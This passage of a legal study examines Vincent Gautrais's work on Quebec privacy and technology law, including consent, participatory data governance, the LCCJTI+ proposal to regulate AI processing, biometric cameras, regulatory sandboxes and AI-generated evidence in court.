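He also gives an example of consent that protected nobody. A Quebec ministry offered an online identity check that asked people to enter a line from their tax return. The ministry compared the entry with its records and then destroyed the entry. People had to consent to this, and the ministry had some trouble explaining what they were consenting to. The only information it kept was the record of their consent. The request annoyed people at best, and at worst made them anxious about something harmless.

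Gautrais concluded that privacy laws cover too much. For example, his own name together with the word "professor" counts as personal information. He was sympathetic to North American writers who would apply these laws only where there is a risk of harm. That approach could miss cases like the bicycle shop, where a postal code, a date and a type of bicycle are each harmless but together may identify someone. A firm that collected them separately could honestly report at each step that there was no risk.

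Others share his doubts about consent. In *Protection de la vie privée dans le contexte des plateformes en ligne* (Privacy Protection in the Context of Online Platforms), Albert-Rochette, Lavis and Meunier (2023) argue that a model based on individual consent is ill-suited to companies whose business is analysing personal data. They also see limits in two popular alternatives: data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on people's behalf, and a legal duty of loyalty owed by the platform.

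Gautrais proposes a collective alternative. In 2023 he and Laville published "Plaidoyer pour une gouvernance participative des données personnelles au Québec" (A Plea for Participatory Governance of Personal Data in Quebec) in a volume honouring Catherine Thibierge, a French scholar of soft law. The lecture of the same year recommends a participatory approach to anonymisation in particular, which is probably where the case for it is strongest. Whether a customer can be identified from the shop's records depends on how many other customers bought the same thing in the same district, and no customer can judge that before clicking "I agree", however carefully they read the notice.

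### Does participation let the state withdraw?

Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), offered an example of participation in practice when it consulted on its draft guidelines for valid consent in 2023. Pierre-Luc Déziel, Karim Benyekhlef, Gautrais and S. Meeùs wrote a twelve-page response, which the CRDP lists among its members' publications for that year. According to the CAI's *Lignes directrices sur les critères de validité du consentement (renseignements personnels)* (2023), the regulator published the final guidelines and a feedback document on 31 October, and took comments on the consultation itself until 18 December.

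The Canadian Marketing Association (CMA) also responded. Its *Submission to the CAI on the guidelines on criteria for valid consent* asked the regulator to remove the section on express consent for identification, tracking and profiling, and to write separate guidelines on the subject in consultation with the association and others in the industry. The CMA argued that these technologies are varied and that the section did not really belong in guidelines on consent. It may have been right that the technologies vary, but it was also asking for a larger part in writing rules for its own members' business.

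Critics of delegation worry that if the state leaves the details to whoever takes part, large firms will write many of them, and the state can then claim that everyone had a chance to speak. Trade associations have staff to draft submissions and attend meetings, which most of the people being tracked lack.

Gautrais concedes most of this. He calls informal norms "le loup dans la bergerie" (the wolf in the sheepfold) and describes the change as a privatisation of norms. He also calls them a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both poison and remedy that he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. In his view, they are a poison because institutions adopt them quickly, without defining them or hearing the other side, and a remedy because firms are often best placed to show what care they took. His main defence of them is that technology is difficult to regulate in any other way.

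That defence is weaker than it looks, because his chapter on Uber and Airbnb shows that judges handled those disputes fairly well using ordinary statutes. He would answer that the disputes involved real cars and apartments in a known place, while an algorithm or a data set is harder for a court to get hold of. The distinction is fair, but it justifies delegating only technical detail, and a legislature can do that while still deciding which uses of data to forbid.

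The state may also be changing its methods more than it is withdrawing. In *Gouvernance publique et force latente du droit* (Public Governance and the Latent Power of the Law), Noreau traces this idea through the work of Daniel Mockle, a Quebec jurist whom Gautrais often cites. In his early writing, Mockle worried that official law might fade away, but he later found that the form of law was slowly changing. The CAI's guidelines fit that description because they are informal norms written by a public body. Such a change can still favour whoever has the money to take part.

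The CRDP's *Rapport final* (2024), a law reform report on which Gautrais worked, discusses the risks of badly controlled participation and ways to make the process more formal. Much would depend on funding and on who makes the final decision. A bicycle shop's customers will not attend a meeting about anonymisation standards, and a consumer group will send someone who understands re-identification only if it can pay them. Even then, a judge would need to be free to find that a shop broke the law despite following the agreed standard.

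## Data, artificial intelligence and the reform of Quebec law

Gautrais was speaking publicly about AI by June 2018, when he spoke on "Gouvernance algorithmique" (Algorithmic Governance) at a legal technology event at the Université de Montréal. The *Cahiers* conference on law and AI followed that November. In February 2019 he joined a round table in Paris on data as the material from which AI systems learn. In May he attended a workshop in Rome on distributed ledgers, smart contracts and AI, which UNCITRAL ran with UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law. The workshop dealt with general contract law, so part of it was familiar to him. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, raise much the same problem as the computers that exchanged orders in the 1990s.

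Gautrais made his main proposal for AI legislation in *LCCJTI+*, the report he wrote with Trudel and Vermeys. Quebec's justice ministry commissioned it in March 2023 and received the final version on 28 November. The report was more than twice the planned length of about fifty pages. Its positions are the authors' own and do not bind the ministry.

### The missing operation

One chapter of the Quebec IT Act regulates four operations on documents: transferring information from one medium to another, keeping it, consulting it and transmitting it. Gautrais and colleagues argue that AI adds an operation nobody could have been expected to foresee in 2001, which they describe as "faire parler les données" (making data talk). They would add it to the list under the name "traitement" (processing). They think the Act would then be a natural base for general rules on AI.

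When a hospital scans an old paper file, it transfers the information. It then retains the scan, lets a doctor consult it and perhaps transmits it to another hospital. The existing rules help keep such files intact and confidential. But if the hospital also runs a program that has learned from ten thousand of these files to estimate how likely a new patient is to be readmitted within a month, the rules don't deal with whether the estimate is any good or whether anyone should tell the patient about it.

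Other rules cover part of this. The paper mentions article 35 of the Act and Law 25, Quebec's 2021 reform of its privacy statutes. Under Law 25, an organisation that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated processing of personal information must tell the person and, on request, explain the main factors. The word "entirely" leaves a large gap, because the rule arguably doesn't apply if a doctor glances at the score before deciding.

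The Act is built around documents, whereas people now talk mostly about data. The authors see no contradiction, because the information in a document is close to data, though information is structured and data is raw. This reasoning works well for an AI system's inputs and outputs but less well for the trained model, which consists largely of numbers adjusted during training. The Act's definition of a document requires information that can be understood as words, sounds or images, and nobody can read those numbers that way. A chapter on processing would therefore need a definition that does not depend on the word "document".

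### Cameras in the pharmacy

The authors give the example of the "intelligent" camera that some companies want to install in pharmacies to catch shoplifters. They argue that articles 40 and following could apply to it because their wording is neutral, although the legislature was thinking in 2001 of fingerprints, hand shapes and irises. Article 41 refers more broadly to a technological document that presents a personal characteristic, and article 45 to a bank of characteristics.

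The wording is less neutral than that, since articles 44 and 45, which contain the strictest rules, use the word "biometric". Article 44 forbids anyone to verify or confirm a person's identity by recording biometric characteristics without the person's express consent and prior notice to the privacy regulator, the CAI. Under article 45, anyone who creates a database of such characteristics must notify the CAI at least 60 days before using it, and the CAI can prohibit it.

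How well these articles work depends on what the camera does. Some systems use biometric identification, comparing each customer's face with a gallery of suspected thieves. In early 2025 the CAI relied on the Act to stop such a project by Metro, a supermarket and pharmacy group that had not planned to ask shoppers for express consent. The Act dates from 2001 and was still enough to block a modern AI system, which is good evidence for the paper's argument that it has aged well.

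Other systems detect gestures rather than faces, such as a hand moving from a shelf to a coat pocket, and alert a guard. They identify nobody, so articles 44 and 45 probably do not apply. A customer may still suffer if the system is wrong and the guard stops her at the door. She would want to know how often it is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about people who look like her. Privacy law governs the video, and human rights law forbids discrimination, but neither sets a general standard for the quality of the analysis. Gesture detection is therefore a stronger reason than face matching to add a chapter on processing.

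The authors also propose moving the biometric rules from the Act to Quebec's two privacy statutes, which is reasonable because a face is personal information. But this would take out of the Act the rules that have done the most to control AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Act is the natural place to regulate it. They would also reconsider article 43, which limits the tracking of people's whereabouts and is probably stricter than the GDPR, particularly for employees.

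### A general Act or an AI statute

Gautrais and colleagues write that technology-neutral laws tend to last longer, while laws about a particular technology can be better adapted to the facts. They take neutrality as the default and allow exceptions for uses of AI that have their own problems, participants and oversight bodies, such as autonomous cars and AI in schools. An autonomous car needs rules on road testing and insurance that would be useless for a program that sorts job applications, and the authorities that license vehicles already exist.

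The European Union's AI Act is the main example of the other approach. It forbids a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, and leaves most of the rest alone. It also places duties directly on developers, who may never handle the documents of the people their systems affect. The paper acknowledges that such European laws come with public bodies to enforce them, and that classifying AI by risk is a strong trend. This complicates its own plan for a neutral chapter on processing, which would cover both a payroll spreadsheet and a recruitment model but would have to treat them differently. Once the legislature had written risk categories into the chapter, it would look much like an AI statute.

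On the other hand, a specific law can become outdated before it is passed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, days after Gautrais and his co-authors delivered their report. The regulation entered into force in August 2024. Its prohibitions applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems.

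Bill C-27, a federal privacy bill introduced in 2022, included a part on AI. Gautrais and his co-authors called the bill "nébuleux" (nebulous) because it left so much, especially on AI, to later regulations. It died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Quebec had not yet added a processing chapter to its own Act either. The bill's death removed one objection to the Quebec plan, that a business might face a federal AI statute and a provincial one with different definitions.

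The better objection is that the Act already gives the government ways to keep it up to date, through orders, regulations and a committee on harmonisation, yet the authors concede that in twenty years "bien peu fut fait" (very little was done). The detailed rules on digital certificates had produced no case law. A general rule on AI processing would depend on the same measures. If the government did not write the orders or fund the committee, the rule would be another broad duty that would leave the details to industry standards and company policies, a pattern Gautrais criticises elsewhere.

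### Who would apply the rules

The harmonisation committee at first dealt mainly with technical standards. A 2021 law extended its mandate to guides, models, guidelines and other documents on the "use of technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. The authors want the committee to also take on what they call "animation normative", which roughly means finding the relevant standards, checking them and getting institutions to talk to each other. One AI system can concern the human rights commission, the privacy regulator and the consumer protection office at once. Each has its own statute, but the authors observe that the consumer, the citizen and the person whose data is at stake are the same people.

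Coordination of this kind has worked in Canada before. Several privacy regulators jointly investigated Clearview AI, a company that collected photographs of faces from the internet, and issued joint findings in 2021. But those regulators already had powers and staff, and they were investigating a single company. The authors say the harmonisation committee would need money. They add that its role overlaps with that of another committee, under the law that created Quebec's ministry of cybersecurity and digital affairs, and that nobody has clearly settled which committee does what.

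The proposals on liability include "imputabilité algorithmique" (algorithmic accountability) and a duty to assess and manage risk. A platform would identify its risks, set limits on them, evaluate them, validate the results and keep the assessment up to date. A supervisory body would analyse this work, and a publication would inform the public. The level of care legally required would depend on how serious the risks were and how much the platform could do about them.

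An online marketplace's ranking algorithm might favour cheap products that sell fast. The company's assessment could then record that counterfeit medicines can rise to the top, set a maximum time for removing them and report how often the company met it. This partly answers the complaint that firms write the evidence of their own compliance, because somebody outside the firm reads it. But the platform still decides which risks to look for, and a supervisor that can only read the file will miss whatever the platform left out. The supervisor would also need access to the system and people able to test it.

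The authors are fairly cautious about software that automates compliance ("regtech"). Banks use such tools to report to regulators, and similar ones have begun to appear for personal data and AI. The authors worry that the tools are hard to explain, differ from one another, and are easier for large organisations to adopt. An automated report can also show that a firm completed every step without showing that the steps were useful.

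Small firms have the opposite problem, because they often don't know how to write any internal rules. The authors think these firms need a model that a legitimate body has drafted or endorsed. The OBVIA guide of February 2023 by Gautrais, Tchiniaev and Guiraud, organised around seven principles, is an earlier attempt at such a model. No firm has to follow it, though a judge could consult it when deciding what a careful firm would have done. OBVIA, an observatory attached to universities, has expertise and some independence from industry but lacks a public mandate. The harmonisation committee could supply one by endorsing a guide after consulting the people it affects.

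### Sandboxes and their safeguards

A regulatory sandbox is a temporary experiment in which a regulator tests a set of rules with the parties concerned. Regulators have used them for financial technology, autonomous vehicles and AI. In the functional terms Gautrais prefers, a sandbox is meant to serve two conflicting purposes, protection and innovation. The authors think it can also help competition, since small firms have fewer resources to work out what the law requires of them.

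The same informality makes sandboxes easy to abuse, and Gautrais and colleagues complain that the laws providing for them do not always include guarantees to compensate for that informality. The guarantees they list are a settled institutional process, rules for selecting participants, ways of reaching consensus and dealing with dissent, transparency, and adequate resources.

A pilot project by the Barreau du Québec now provides a case on which to test the list. The government's official gazette published a draft regulation for the project in May 2026. For up to two years, approved providers, whether lawyers or not, could use tools such as generative AI to do some work that the law reserves for lawyers, including giving legal advice but not representing anyone in court. Fleury (2026), in *IA : le Barreau sous le feu des critiques*, reports strong opposition in the comments sent to the Office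 des professions, the body that oversees Quebec's professional orders. Université Laval's law faculty asked for the project to be withdrawn completely, and the bar of Longueuil warned that it would start a change that nobody could reverse.

The project handles selection quite well. The Barreau would analyse the risks of each application with a committee of outside experts and refuse the most dangerous. Its director general, Catherine Ouimet, expects to approve perhaps eight to ten providers. Each would carry liability and cyber insurance and report periodically, and the Barreau might itself review what a provider gives its first thirty clients. This review is the most useful condition because it would catch bad advice before many people had relied on it.

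The project is weaker on transparency and dissent. Ouimet promises that providers will be very open, but the critics' comments came to light through an access to information request. The Barreau's leaders say they have since clarified the project and reassured most of the critics they met. Satisfying Gautrais's list would require more than private reassurance, for instance a published reply to each main objection. Longueuil's worry also has some basis in Ontario, where Ouimet says a similar sandbox has run for six years and has fourteen authorised providers. An experiment that lasts that long is hard to distinguish from a permanent regime. A sandbox should have an end date, and the regulator should state beforehand what results would count as failure.

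### Techniques of proof and technical proof

*LCCJTI+* leaves out evidence because Gautrais had covered it in his 2020 study for the same ministry. He addressed evidence and AI in "Preuve et intelligence artificielle : techniques de preuve face à la preuve technique" (Evidence and Artificial Intelligence: Proof Techniques versus Technical Proof), a chapter in a 2023 comparative volume on AI law edited by Céline Castets-Renard and Jessica Eynard. The CRDP lists the chapter in both French and English versions. The two editors also supervised a thesis on the subject, *La preuve en droit des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* by Pons (2024), and Gautrais was an examiner at its defence in Toulouse in October 2024.

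The title plays on the difference between techniques of proof, which are legal tools such as presumptions, witnesses and the burden of proof, and technical proof, which a machine produces. Quebec's legal tools were made for machines that store and send information, and they are harder to apply when a machine draws a conclusion.

The customer whom a guard stopped because of a gesture camera might sue the pharmacy, which would then produce the video and a log entry reading "theft, 94 per cent". The rules on integrity work well enough for the video. For the log, they let the pharmacy show that the system issued that alert at that moment and that nobody has edited the entry since, but not that the alert was correct. The presumption in article 7 does not help the pharmacy here, because since *Benisty* it covers only the medium.

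The figure of 94 per cent may also mislead the judge. If one visit in 200 involves a theft, 10,000 visits include 50 thefts and 9,950 honest visits. A system that detects 90 per cent of thefts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest visits would catch 45 of the thefts and flag 199 of the honest visits. Only 45 of its 244 alerts, or about 18 per cent, would be right. To weigh the alert, the judge needs the rate of false alarms and the frequency of theft in that shop, and neither is in the log.

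The customer almost certainly does not have those numbers, though the pharmacy or its supplier may. She could hire an expert, but that might cost more than she hopes to recover, and the expert would still need access to the system. A duty to assess risks and keep the results would help her, because the test records would exist before the dispute began and she could ask for them. If the pharmacy had never tested the camera, the judge could reasonably give the alert very little weight.

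Vernier (2026) reports in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* that Quebec's four main courts have adopted guidelines on judges' use of AI, after earlier ones for litigants. Guidelines on judges' own tools do not settle how far judges should trust the output of a party's AI system. A judge who accepts a figure such as "94 per cent" without asking where it came from could unintentionally come close to letting a program decide the case.
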